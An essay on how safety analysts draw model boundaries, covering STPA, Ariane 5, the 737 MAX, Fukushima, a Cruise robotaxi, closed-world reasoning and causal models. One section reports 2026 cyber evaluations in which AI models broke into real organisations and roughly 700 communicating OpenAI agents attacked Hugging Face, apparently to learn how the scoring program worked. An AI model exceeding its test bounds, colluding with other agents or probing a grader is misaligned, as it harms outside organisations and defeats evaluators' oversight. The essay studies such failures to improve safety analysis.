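Some systems thinkers object that drawing a boundary is a value judgement, whatever rule an engineer uses. C. West Churchman argued that the boundary determines whose interests count and what knowledge is relevant. Werner Ulrich developed this idea into twelve questions for planners, including who benefits from a plan, who speaks for the people it affects but does not involve, and which conditions the decision-maker should not control. Gerald Midgley studied what happens when people disagree about how wide a boundary should be, and how those inside the wider boundary but outside the narrower one become marginalised.

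On this view, a boundary based on control reflects the existing distribution of power, because what designers control depends on their employer, their budget and the law. People who live below a dam and have no say in running it are treated as part of the environment, just as the weather is.

Leveson's work suggests a reply. She accepts that no set of hazards is right or wrong, and says that what matters is which hazards the stakeholders agree to avoid. In STPA, value judgements enter through the list of losses, and a loss can involve people or things outside the boundary. Deaths in the city can therefore count fully even though the city is not part of the nuclear plant. She also argues that somebody should analyse the larger system of companies, regulators and local governments. For a chemical plant, that analysis would include zoning laws, evacuation and medical care.

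This reply seems right about the boundary, but it moves the dispute to who gets to list the losses. Leveson and Thomas give users, producers, customers and operators as examples of stakeholders, and say that management, government regulations or customers may define the losses. They do not name neighbours, although their examples of losses include injury to people in general.

An application to frontier AI shows how this list affects which harms count. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied an AI company that uses an AI agent in its own research, and put the company inside the boundary and the internet outside it. All six losses he lists are the company's own, although he notes that a full analysis might include other stakeholders' losses, such as damage to national security. Under these six, harm to outsiders would count only if it affected the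 company, for instance through a fine.

### The town below the reservoir

The rule of control leaves the town out of the reservoir model, because the gate's designers control neither where people live nor how much water the channel can carry. But they do control the release. If deaths downstream are on the list of losses, a release above 3 is a hazard, and the designers need a second constraint that u must not exceed 3. The original rule of releasing 4 breaks this constraint and the harmless rule of releasing 3 satisfies it, so the analyst can tell them apart without modelling the town. If the list contains only damage to the dam, however, she will overlook the town, which was also missing from the original specification.

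The limit of 3 comes from the channel, so the designers need to know something about the world outside the boundary to leave it out safely. Suppose debris can reduce the channel's capacity to 2.5. In the worst case, any release above 2.5 is a hazard. If releases stay at or below 2.5 and the inflow is 3 in every step, the level rises by at least 0.5 per step. Starting from 7, it reaches 10 within six steps and is over its limit by the seventh, so no rule for the gate can satisfy both constraints. The analyst also has to decide how bad the worst case should be, because a landslide could block the channel completely, and then any release would be a hazard.

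The gate's designers cannot resolve this conflict on their own. Raising the dam wall would only delay the overflow if the inflow stayed at 3. A lasting solution might be to keep the channel clear or to stop people living on the low ground beside it, but the local council would probably have to do either. An analysis that considers these options has to treat the council as one of the controllers. The same rule then puts the channel and the houses inside the boundary, because the council has some control over both.

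## What has gone wrong when the boundary was drawn too narrowly?

Analysts rarely find out whether they drew a boundary in the right place, because they have little reason to check when nothing goes wrong. After an accident, investigators compare the assumptions in the analysis with what happened. They have done so for a rocket, an airliner, a nuclear plant, a robotaxi and, in 2026, tests of AI systems.

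A boundary can be too narrow in three ways, all of which could occur at the reservoir:

- A variable is missing. The reservoir model has no variable for the town.
- A variable is present with the wrong range. The model includes the inflow but caps it at 3, and the upstream dam sends 5.
- A dependence is missing between variables that are present. If storms both swell the river and cut the power to the gate, an analyst who treats these as unrelated will think the combination much rarer than it is.

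### Ariane 5: a range from an older rocket

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its maiden flight on 4 June 1996, about 39 seconds after its main engine ignited. The failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes the analysis behind that software. The developers had examined every operation that could cause an error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, both to limit the computer's workload and because they believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin.

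One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted this value to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value never came near that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew a different path and built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Just under 37 seconds after ignition, the value exceeded the limit and the backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required. The active unit did the same a twentieth of a second later. The main computer then read that unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

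The calculation that failed had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. Ariane 4 needed it so that crews could restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989.

The developers had considered the variable but misjudged the range of values it could take. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board attributed the loss to errors in specification and design, and recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests.

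The error was fatal because the design did not account for a dependence between the main unit and its spare. Both ran the same software, so both had the same design error. The Board criticised a culture in the Ariane programme of addressing only random hardware failures, which a spare unit protects well against.

### Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who would respond at once

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX automatically lowers the aircraft's nose when a sensor indicates that the wing is meeting the air at too steep an angle. In its hazard assessment, Boeing considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Engineers reproduced the resulting movement of the tail surface in a flight simulator and had pilots respond to it.

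Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counteract it immediately without exceptional skill and follow the procedures they had memorised. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". When it extended MCAS to lower speeds, it repeated the evaluation and kept the classification. The assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

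The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed this work after two crashes. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the simulator tests had reproduced the movement but none of the faults that could cause it. On both accident flights, a false reading from one sensor caused the movement. It also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

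On the Lion Air flight of 29 October 2018, the nose-down commands came more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew fully countered all but the last few, and all 189 people on board died. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a different crew eventually disconnected the motor that moves the tail surface and landed safely. Another 157 people died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight of 10 March 2019. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as Boeing had assumed.

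The case fits better as a missing dependence than as a missing variable. Boeing did leave the alarms out of this assessment, but they were part of the aircraft's own design, and the important omission was that they would occur together with the false activation. Boeing tested the pilots' response as though it did not depend on why MCAS had activated. The NTSB, working from preliminary accident reports, concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of multiple alerts on pilots.

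The classification mattered because more severe hazards carry stricter design requirements. An analyst who treated pilots the way STPA treats the wind would have assumed that they might not respond in time, and would presumably have classified the hazard as more severe.

### Fukushima Daiichi: one wave and twelve generators

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant survived the earthquake of 11 March 2011 largely as its designers intended. The three operating reactors shut down automatically. When the quake cut the outside power supply, emergency diesel generators started and kept the cooling systems running. The tsunami arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake.

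According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the plant's designers based their maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres on a single event, the wave that an earthquake in Chile sent to a nearby port in 1960. The seawalls were built for 5.5 metres. In 2009 the operator, TEPCO, raised its estimate to 6.1 metres and moved some pump motors higher. The largest wave in 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres, above the range of tsunami heights that the analysis had covered.

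The water also exposed a dependence that the model had left out. It disabled the generators, their cooling pumps or the electrical equipment connecting them to the plant. Two air-cooled generators seem to have escaped the water, but their switchgear was in a flooded basement. Only one of the plant's thirteen generators kept running. Five of the six reactor units lost all alternating current, and three of those soon lost battery power too. Without adequate cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted.

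TEPCO's probabilistic studies had left out flooding as a common cause of failure. Its plans for severe accidents assumed that alternating current would return promptly and that battery power would always be available.

A calculation shows why such an omission matters. Suppose a plant has two generators, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. Now suppose a flood also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling both when they are needed. The chance of losing both rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times as high. Making each generator ten times more reliable would barely reduce that chance, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the flood.

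The IAEA concluded that a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was unthinkable. Plant operators accepted this assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it.

### The Cruise robotaxi: a person beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The driverless car braked too late, struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet. She was injured but survived.

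Cruise had designed the pull-over to make its cars safer after a collision by bringing them to a stable stop. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's software misread the collision as a side impact and began the pull-over a twentieth of a second after the car had stopped. Remote staff connected only after the pull-over had begun. The car stopped again because a wheel was slipping; its software had not recognised that a woman was trapped. Without the wheel slip, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

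Exponent found that the car kept moving because its software was wrong about three things: where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was (Carrier Management, 2024). Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and, according to Krisher (2023), updated the software so that they would stay stopped in similar cases.

The model was missing a variable for the person under the car. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them, so the model that guided the pull-over did not include her. Before the crash, the model was also missing a dependence. The car was tracking both the pedestrian and the other vehicle, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for that possibility.

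This evidence has limits. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. Both commissioned reports also excluded safety engineering practices, so they are better evidence about the car's model of the street than about Cruise's hazard analysis.

### AI evaluations that reached real organisations

AI companies give their models practice targets to test whether the models can carry out cyberattacks. These tests are safe only if the models' actions stay within the test environment. In 2026, models at two companies acted outside the test environment.

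According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model's malicious software ran on 15 systems. The organisations were a missing variable because the evaluations were supposed to involve only practice targets.

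The other case involved OpenAI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision. During a cyber evaluation in July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

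Hugging Face was a missing variable here too. The evaluators also knew about every agent but treated them as separate, so they missed the dependence created by contact between agents. Testing one agent at a time is a poor guide to what hundreds can do when they share their findings.

The first public sign of trouble came from outside the test, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

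### What could the analysts have known?

After an accident, any boundary that left out its cause looks too narrow. Investigators know which omission mattered, but the analysts who drew the boundary would have had to pick it out from everything else they left out. It is fairer to judge the analysts by the information they had, or could reasonably have obtained, before the accident.

| Case | Kind of omission | What was available beforehand |
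|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Wrong range, missing dependence | The planned trajectory and a feasible ground test |
| 737 MAX | Missing dependence | The aircraft's own alarm design |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Wrong range, missing dependence | A calculated wave of about 15 metres and an earlier leak |
| Cruise | Missing variable, missing dependence | Common knowledge about collisions |
| AI evaluations | Missing variable, missing dependence | The test configuration and the purpose of the tests |

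The diagnosis fits Ariane 5 best. Engineers knew the planned trajectory, and the Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. The project had intended to include the real inertial reference units in its full flight simulations but decided against it in 1992. The Board accepted the reasons as technically valid but thought there was a definite risk in relying on the units' separate tests and their record on Ariane 4. It also acknowledged that reviews in such a programme catch thousands of problems and that design errors like this one are not easy to detect.

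TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima plant, made trial calculations between 2007 and 2009 that assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 and produced a wave of around 15 metres. TEPCO and the regulator decided that the result needed further study, which was still in progress when the tsunami came, and TEPCO had taken no interim measures in response. TEPCO had a partial defence, because the earthquake was of magnitude 9.0, which it describes as the largest in Japan's recorded history, and Japanese scientists had not considered one of that size credible off Fukushima. But the trial calculations had already shown that a smaller earthquake could cause a flood of around 15 metres.

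The missing dependence was easier to find. In 1991, a corroded pipe in Unit 1 leaked 20 cubic metres of water an hour, and some of it got into the room with the reactor's emergency power system. Analysts who disagreed about tsunamis could still have asked what would happen if the basement flooded, whatever the source of the water. An STPA analyst might treat the flooded basement as the hazard in this way, without needing a tsunami forecast.

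Other plants on the same coast show how much a physical margin can help when a forecast is wrong. According to figures published by the American Nuclear Society, the wave was about 13 metres high at Onagawa, where the ground was at 13.8 metres. At Fukushima Daini, the wave reached 6.5 to 7 metres, above the listed design level of 5.2 metres, but the ground was at 12 metres. The reactors at both plants shut down safely. At the four worst-hit units of Fukushima Daiichi, the ground was at only 10 metres.

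Other nuclear operators shared some of TEPCO's assumptions. The IAEA notes that planning for an accident at only one reactor at a time was typical international practice. INPO (2012), an American nuclear industry body, concluded that the wider industry had also been unprepared for such extreme conditions. Judging an analyst against her peers may therefore excuse an omission that the whole profession makes.

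Guidance likewise allowed Boeing's assumptions. But in 2002 a joint study by the FAA and industry had warned that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory. Boeing's engineers also knew which alarms a false sensor reading would set off and could have simulated them together. It is less certain what they would have learned from this, since one of the three crews with this fault landed safely.

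In the Cruise accident, the dragging is much harder to excuse than the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car could not have predicted the crash. Cruise staff called the idea of tracking the pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical". Koopman uses Exponent's data to argue that the danger was visible earlier, and that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented the car from hitting her. Foreseeing the risk of dragging required only knowing that a person struck by a car may end up beneath it, not predicting the first collision. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have stopped to investigate.

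The AI evaluators had a specific reason to plan for a failure of isolation. They were testing the models because the models might be able to break into computer systems, so having a real organisation within reach was an obvious danger. A check of the test environment could also, in principle, have found Anthropic's configuration error.

In all five cases, relevant information existed before the harm. The analysts mostly went wrong by treating something they could have known about as irrelevant, improbable or separate. This does not show that boundary failures are usually foreseeable. These accidents are well known partly because investigators could explain them, and investigators look for missed warnings.

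### How often do omissions cause accidents?

These investigations cover particular events and don't estimate how often incomplete hazard analysis contributes to accidents in general. The Ariane inquiry comes closest to counting the omissions that mattered and those that didn't. The developers left three variables unprotected, and one of them caused the failure. They had applied the same kind of reasoning to the other two, and the Board did not find fault with it there.

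A count based only on accidents would not show how much a wider boundary would help. Suppose investigators found a serious omission behind every accident they studied. That finding would do little to explain the accidents if nine in ten accident-free projects had equally serious omissions, but it would make a much better case for widening boundaries if only one in ten did. To find out which is true, someone would have to examine accident-free projects as closely as investigators examine accidents.

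## Can the relevant facts be listed in advance?

Before each accident in the previous section, relevant information existed, but it was mixed in with many facts that turned out not to matter. A complete list of the relevant facts would have helped, if somebody could have written one. Computer scientists have studied a small version of this problem since the 1970s, because a program that answers questions from a database needs a rule for facts the database leaves out.

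### A timetable without gaps

The usual rule for databases is the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement that is neither in the database nor implied by it as false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, illustrated this with an airline's records. If no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a reader concludes that it does not.

The rule saves a lot of writing. In another of Reiter's examples, a database covers four teachers and three students. Of the twelve possible pairs, it lists the four in which the teacher teaches the student. Without the closed-world assumption, somebody would have to add the other eight as negative facts. Under the open-world assumption, a program accepts only what it can prove from the entries. If a user asks who does not teach student B, the program returns no one, whereas under the closed-world assumption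 it returns the two teachers who have no entry for B.

Formally, call a statement like "a teaches B" a basic fact. Write DB ⊢ F if F follows from the database DB, DB ⊬ F if it does not, and ¬F for "not F". The closed-world assumption adds the set

N = {¬F : F is a basic fact and DB ⊬ F}

and the program answers from DB and N together. Every basic fact is then either true or false, and "unknown" is never an answer.

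Reiter points out that treating unlisted facts as false presumes total knowledge of the subject, though he thinks most applications warrant that presumption. An airline timetable clearly does, because the airline decides which flights exist. An engineer's list of the dams above a reservoir is different, because a dam left off the list still exists.

Even where people control the list, they have to agree on what an omission means. In an example from the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, users record only the electrical switches that are up, and the program takes any other switch to be down. This doesn't work if users also leave out switches they haven't checked.

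### Concluding "no" from a failed search

To use the closed-world assumption, a program must establish that it cannot prove something. *Negation as Failure* (Clark, 1978) described a rule for this, which infers ¬P when every possible proof of P fails. Suppose a program for the reservoir contains two rules: a surge occurs if there is a storm, and a surge occurs if an upstream dam opens. Its records show neither a storm nor an open dam. Both attempts to prove a surge fail, so the program concludes that there is no surge.

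Clark showed that every negative conclusion reached in this way follows by ordinary logic from what he called the completed database. Completing the database means treating its rules as exhaustive, so "a surge occurs if there is a storm or an open dam" becomes "a surge occurs if and only if there is a storm or an open dam". Jaffar and colleagues (1983), in *Completeness of the Negation as Failure Rule*, proved the converse for an important class of programs: if the negation of a basic fact follows from the completed program, negation as failure can find it. Neither result shows that storms and open dams are the only causes of surges on the real river.

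A program may have to withdraw conclusions of this kind when it gets new information. Ordinary logic is monotonic, meaning that a proof remains valid when premises are added, but negation as failure is not. If an operator records that the upstream dam is open, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that there is no surge, even though its earlier reasoning contained no mistake.

A safety case for the reservoir contains reasoning of both kinds. The three-line proof is monotonic. It shows that if the inflow stays between 0 and 3, the level stays at or below 10, and no new fact about the valley can invalidate it. But suppose the engineers believe the inflow stays in this range because they know of nothing that could push it higher. That belief rests on negation as failure, and one new fact can overturn it. The claim that the real reservoir is safe depends on both the proof and this belief,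 so it is no more secure than the belief.

### When the assumption contradicts itself

The closed-world assumption fails when someone knows that at least one of two things is true but not which. Suppose the engineers know that at least one of two upstream sluices is open. Let P be the statement that the first is open and Q the statement that the second is. The database contains only "P or Q".

1. P does not follow from the database, so the assumption adds ¬P.
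2. Q does not follow either, so it adds ¬Q.
3. ¬P and ¬Q together say that both sluices are closed, which contradicts "P or Q".

In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, including that the reservoir is safe. An open-world program handles such cases easily. Reiter describes four people, each in one of two cities, and a database that gives the location of only two of them. Such a program can report that each of the others is in one city or the other, whereas a program using the closed-world assumption would conclude that they are in neither.

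Reiter proved that no contradiction can arise if the database is itself consistent and consists of Horn clauses, which are statements with at most one positive part ("P or Q" has two). A plain timetable qualifies, because each entry states a single positive fact. But this guarantee does not cover omissions. If a clerk deletes half the flights, the remaining entries are still Horn clauses and the timetable is still consistent.

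### The rowboat and the sea monster

The preconditions of an action are similarly hard to list. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of more requirements, and a rule that included them all would be almost impossible to use.

McCarthy illustrates this with an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle never said there wasn't one. If the questioner rules out bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter. When the solver hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

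McCarthy's answer was to write a single rule, that the boat can cross unless something prevents it, and then to assume that the only things preventing it are those the known facts require. He called this circumscription. Let A(P) be a sentence containing what is known about a property P. Circumscribing P in A adds every statement of the form

[A(Φ) and ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x)),

where Φ is any property expressible in the language, and ∀x means "for every x". In words, if Φ meets all the conditions that A places on P, and everything with Φ also has P, then everything with P has Φ. So nothing has P unless it must.

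Let P(x) mean that x can stop the reservoir gate from opening, and suppose the engineers know that power cuts and ice both can. Let Φ(x) mean "x is a power cut or x is ice". Both conditions in the brackets hold, so by circumscription we can conclude that nothing else can stop the gate, and that it will open if the power is on and there is no ice. If someone later adds that floating tree trunks can also stop the gate, this conclusion no longer follows.

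Circumscription also handles the case that the closed-world assumption could not. If the engineers know only that at least one of two things, power cuts or ice, can stop the gate, circumscription implies that exactly one of them can and that nothing else can, but it doesn't determine which one.

McCarthy described the conclusions of circumscription as conjectures that the facts under consideration include all the relevant ones. In a puzzle, by convention, nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions, so circumscription acts as a rule of inference. In a real river crossing, the result is a hypothesis, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it. He also noted that the result depends on which properties the author chose to describe the situation, so circumscription cannot correct a poor choice of variables.

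Circumscription can also err in the wrong direction for a safety proof. Circumscribing what can stop the gate assumes as few dangers as the facts allow, while an over-approximation allows for at least as many as there are. The same rule is cautious when applied to safeguards. If no record mentions a backup pump, assuming there is none can at worst lead to unnecessary expense. If an engineer therefore treats her list of safeguards as closed and her list of threats as open, the first line of the reservoir proof fails, because she cannot prove that the gate will release 4 when the level reaches 7 if anything might stop it from opening.

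### Fodor's argument that relevance has no limits

McCarthy's method leaves someone to collect the relevant facts before circumscribing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that no fixed procedure can do this, even for facts a person already knows. He contrasted general thinking with perception, which draws on only some of a person's information. In a familiar illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them and found them the same. Deciding what to believe, he thought, has no such restriction. His argument runs roughly as follows:

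1. People form most of their beliefs by inferences that the evidence supports but does not guarantee.
2. The best-understood inferences of this kind are those of science, where confirmation is isotropic: any established fact may turn out to bear on any hypothesis. Botany could in principle constrain astronomy, if somebody saw a connection.
3. Scientific confirmation is also Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well a hypothesis is supported depends on features of the whole body of belief, such as its overall simplicity.
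4. Ordinary belief formation resembles science in both respects.
5. A local procedure consults only a fixed part of what someone knows. By premise 2 it can miss relevant facts, and by premise 3 it cannot properly judge the support for a belief.
6. So no local procedure can settle in advance which facts are relevant.

Suppose the reservoir's gauge shows an inflow of 5, which the model does not allow. The gauge could be faulty, or a dam could be missing from the maps. Which is more likely depends on the gauge's history, readings elsewhere, how reliable the maps have been and much else. The engineer weighs these together and can't say beforehand which will matter.

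### How people seem to manage

People do reach sensible decisions without reviewing everything they know, so critics have looked for a weak premise, and many have attacked the fourth. Peter Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, points out that science is public, draws on written records and changes over months or centuries, whereas a person often thinks alone for seconds or minutes. He sees no reason to expect unaided thought to do what science can do, but concedes that this makes the problem more tractable without removing it. In *So how does the mind work*, Steven Pinker similarly accuses Fodor of confusing common sense with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia. The psychologist John Morton, in *Too little and too latent* (1985), doubted that his own beliefs were as well integrated as Fodor took his to be.

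In *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition*, Fuller and Samuels argue that Fodor conflated several claims about the holism of science, and so misjudged what that holism implies about everyday thought. *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (2016) defends the analogy between science and everyday thought against them, but concludes that the two are not alike in precisely the way Fodor claimed.

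This debate matters for psychology, but it would do little to reassure a safety engineer even if the critics were right. Building a world model is much more like science than like everyday thought. Teams work on it for months, keep records, and want conclusions that will withstand evidence from any source. Fodor's second and third premises could therefore hold for this work even if the fourth is false.

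Another reply is that people rely on heuristics, which search a small part of what a person knows and usually find enough. Carruthers and Richard Samuels have defended versions of this idea. It plausibly explains everyday reasoning, but a shortcut that usually works can still miss the rare case that causes an accident, much as random play rarely reached the missing rule in Aguilar Martín's board game.

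Shanahan and Baars propose a different mechanism in *Applying Global Workspace Theory to the Frame Problem*. In global workspace theory, many specialised processes work in parallel and share a central workspace. These parallel processes, rather than a central one, are responsible for determining what is relevant, as Shanahan explains in the interview *Consciousness and Philosophy of Mind*.

Engineers can copy this arrangement by sending a draft model to hydrologists, electricians and the local council, and asking each to look for omissions in their own field. Together, these reviewers would probably find more omissions than a single analyst would. The method still depends on somebody in the group knowing about the upstream dam and recognising that it matters.

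### What is evidence for what, and what causes what

Even if isotropy holds and any fact could be evidence about the reservoir's water level, only some facts can affect that level, and the boundary of a safety model depends on which ones can. Suppose a hiker's photograph shows a concrete wall across the river 40 kilometres upstream of the reservoir. The photograph may be the best evidence the engineer ever gets about the inflow, but destroying it would not change the river. Her model therefore has to include the dam but can leave out the photograph.

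Physical processes often limit where and how soon an event can have effects. Rain on the far side of a ridge drains into another valley. If a surge travels down the river at no more than 10 kilometres an hour, water released from the dam in the photograph takes at least four hours to arrive.

AI researchers have also made more progress with effects than with evidence. Shanahan and Baars describe the original frame problem as how a program can infer what an action does without reasoning explicitly about all the obvious things it does not do. In Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it. A program should also infer that pressing the switch does not change the owner. With 20 actions and 50 properties, spelling everything out could take 1,000 statements, most of them about properties that an action leaves unchanged.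 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, this technical problem is now more or less solved. Philosophers later raised objections under the same name, which Lormand regards as only superficially related to it.

However, a modeller cannot learn an action's effects from the technical solutions. For moving blocks, for example, McCarthy suggested assuming that whatever cannot be shown to move stays where it was. This is a closed-world assumption about effects. If an engineer has not listed flooding among the effects of opening the gate, the program will infer that the town stays dry.

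The engineer needs evidence to find out what the effects and causes are, so isotropy applies again. A photograph, an old newspaper or a chance remark could overturn her belief that nothing upstream can raise the inflow above 3. Distinguishing evidence from causes therefore doesn't give her a complete list of the facts she should consult.

It can still reduce the number of causal claims the engineer has to get right. Suppose the river could reach the reservoir only through a rock tunnel too narrow to carry more than 3 units of water per step. Dams, storms and melting snow upstream could not then raise the inflow above 3, so she would not have to list them. She would have to be right about the tunnel's capacity, which she can measure, and that water has no other way in.

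That last claim is a negative, and she reaches it much as Clark's program does, by searching and finding nothing. The program can search its whole database, but she can search only the places she thinks of. Finding nothing is stronger evidence when the search is more likely to detect what is there. Suppose she gives an underground stream a probability of 10 per cent, and a survey would detect such a stream 95 times in 100. If the survey finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9), or about 0.6 per cent. If the survey detects only half of such streams, the probability falls only to about 5 per cent.

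McCarthy objected to relying on probabilities in this way because people usually settle on the normal interpretation of a situation before they consider bridges and sea monsters, let alone how likely they are. The engineer can assign a probability to the underground stream only because she has already thought of it.

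## Which causal conditions allow a variable to be left out?

A safety engineer may use any fact as evidence, but her model only has to cover things that can affect the outcomes she cares about. To decide which of those she can leave out, she needs a precise way to state what affects what. The usual tool is a structural causal model, which consists of a list of variables and, for each variable the model explains, an equation that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. In the reservoir model, the controller's rule gives the release u from the level h, and the next level h′ is h + w − u. The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, so arrows run from h to u and from h, w and u to h′.

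The equations have a causal direction that algebra does not preserve. Rearranging the second one gives w = h′ − h + u, which is equally true, but pumping water into the reservoir would not make the river flow faster. To represent an intervention, an analyst deletes a variable's own equation and sets its value directly. For example, do(u = 4) means that somebody forces a release of 4 whatever the level. Observing a release of 4 is different because the controller releases 4 only at levels of 7 or more, so the next level is at least 3. After a forced release of 4, the next level can be lower, for example 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 when the level is 5 and there is no inflow.

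Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines point out in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* that almost every variable would count as a cause of almost every other if causation were taken strictly. For example, a dictator could make the number of births in Chicago depend on the price of tea in China. In practice, people judge causes over a limited range of circumstances. An engineer who claims that nothing in the next valley affects her reservoir is assuming that nobody digs a tunnel between the two.

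### Causal sufficiency

Spirtes and colleagues call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if it contains every common cause of two or more of its members. The set may leave out a common cause that has the same value throughout the population. They assume that in a causally sufficient set, once a variable's direct causes are known, no other variables except its effects give more information about it. This assumption, called the causal Markov condition, helps researchers draw conclusions about causes from statistics. Spirtes and colleagues don't make it for sets that are not causally sufficient.

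A storm that swells the river and also cuts the gate's power is a common cause of w and u, so it has to be in the model. A private cause, which affects only one variable in the set, can be left out. Spirtes and colleagues illustrate this with an electronic component that passes current only when both of its inputs carry current. The second input carries current 40 per cent of the time, independently of the first. Someone who doesn't know about the second input will find that the component passes current in 40 per cent of the cases where the first input is on, and never when it is off. She will wrongly think that the component is partly random, but she will be right that the first input affects it and right about how often current passes when that input is on.

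A safety proof, however, can fail if it leaves out a private cause. The dam upstream of the reservoir is a private cause if it affects only the inflow. The engineer can omit it and still have a causally sufficient set, yet a surge of 5 from the dam can send the level over the limit. Causal sufficiency protects her estimates of what causes what, but it does not ensure that her range for w, from 0 to 3, covers every surge the dam can produce.

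The exception for constant causes is risky too. Suppose the gate and a backup pump draw power from a grid that has never failed in the records. The grid's recorded value is then constant, so the set of variables is causally sufficient without it, even though a blackout would disable the gate and the pump together.

### Leaving out an intermediate step

An analyst can also leave out a step between a cause and its effect. In an example from Spirtes and colleagues, a child is exposed to chickenpox, becomes infected and gets a rash. A model that leaves out the infection still correctly represents exposure as a cause of the rash.

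A procedure called latent projection, which goes back to Verma and Pearl's *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (1990), redraws a graph without its omitted variables. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) gives exact rules. In outline, two remaining variables A and B get:

- an arrow from A to B, if there was one before or if a chain of arrows leads from A to B through omitted variables only
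- a double-headed arrow, if an omitted variable leads to both A and B through such chains

*Causal models in string diagrams* (2023) explains that simply deleting the omitted variables would lose the connections that run through them. Suppose a full model of the reservoir includes the storm, the power supply, the controller's command c and the motor that moves the gate. Leaving out the motor turns the chain from command to motor to release into a single arrow. Leaving out the storm and the power supply puts a double-headed arrow between w and u, which shows that they share a cause the model doesn't describe. According to *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (2017), the new graph preserves the independence relations that the full graph implied among the remaining variables.

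The equations combine in the same way. If the motor's movement is m = c and the release is u = m, then u = c, and this shorter equation is right for every command the controller sends unless something changes the motor. If ice halves the movement, so that m = c/2, a command of 4 releases only 2. With an inflow of 3, a level of 10 then rises to 11. The shorter model leaves out the motor, so it gives an engineer no reason to ask about ice. Likewise, a vaccine that stops exposure from leading to infection would make the model of the rash wrong, even though it doesn't change exposure.

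Latent projection therefore works for interventions on the remaining variables, as long as the omitted mechanisms do not change. Feedback can also cause problems. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) gives an example where dropping variables from a model with loops leaves connections that the projected graph lacks. The reservoir model does not have this problem because a release affects only later levels.

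### Markov blankets

A variable's Markov blanket is a set of variables which, once known, makes it statistically independent of all others in the model. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) states that a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects are enough to form one. The paper describes such independence as giving a reasoning system "permission to ignore" the other variables.

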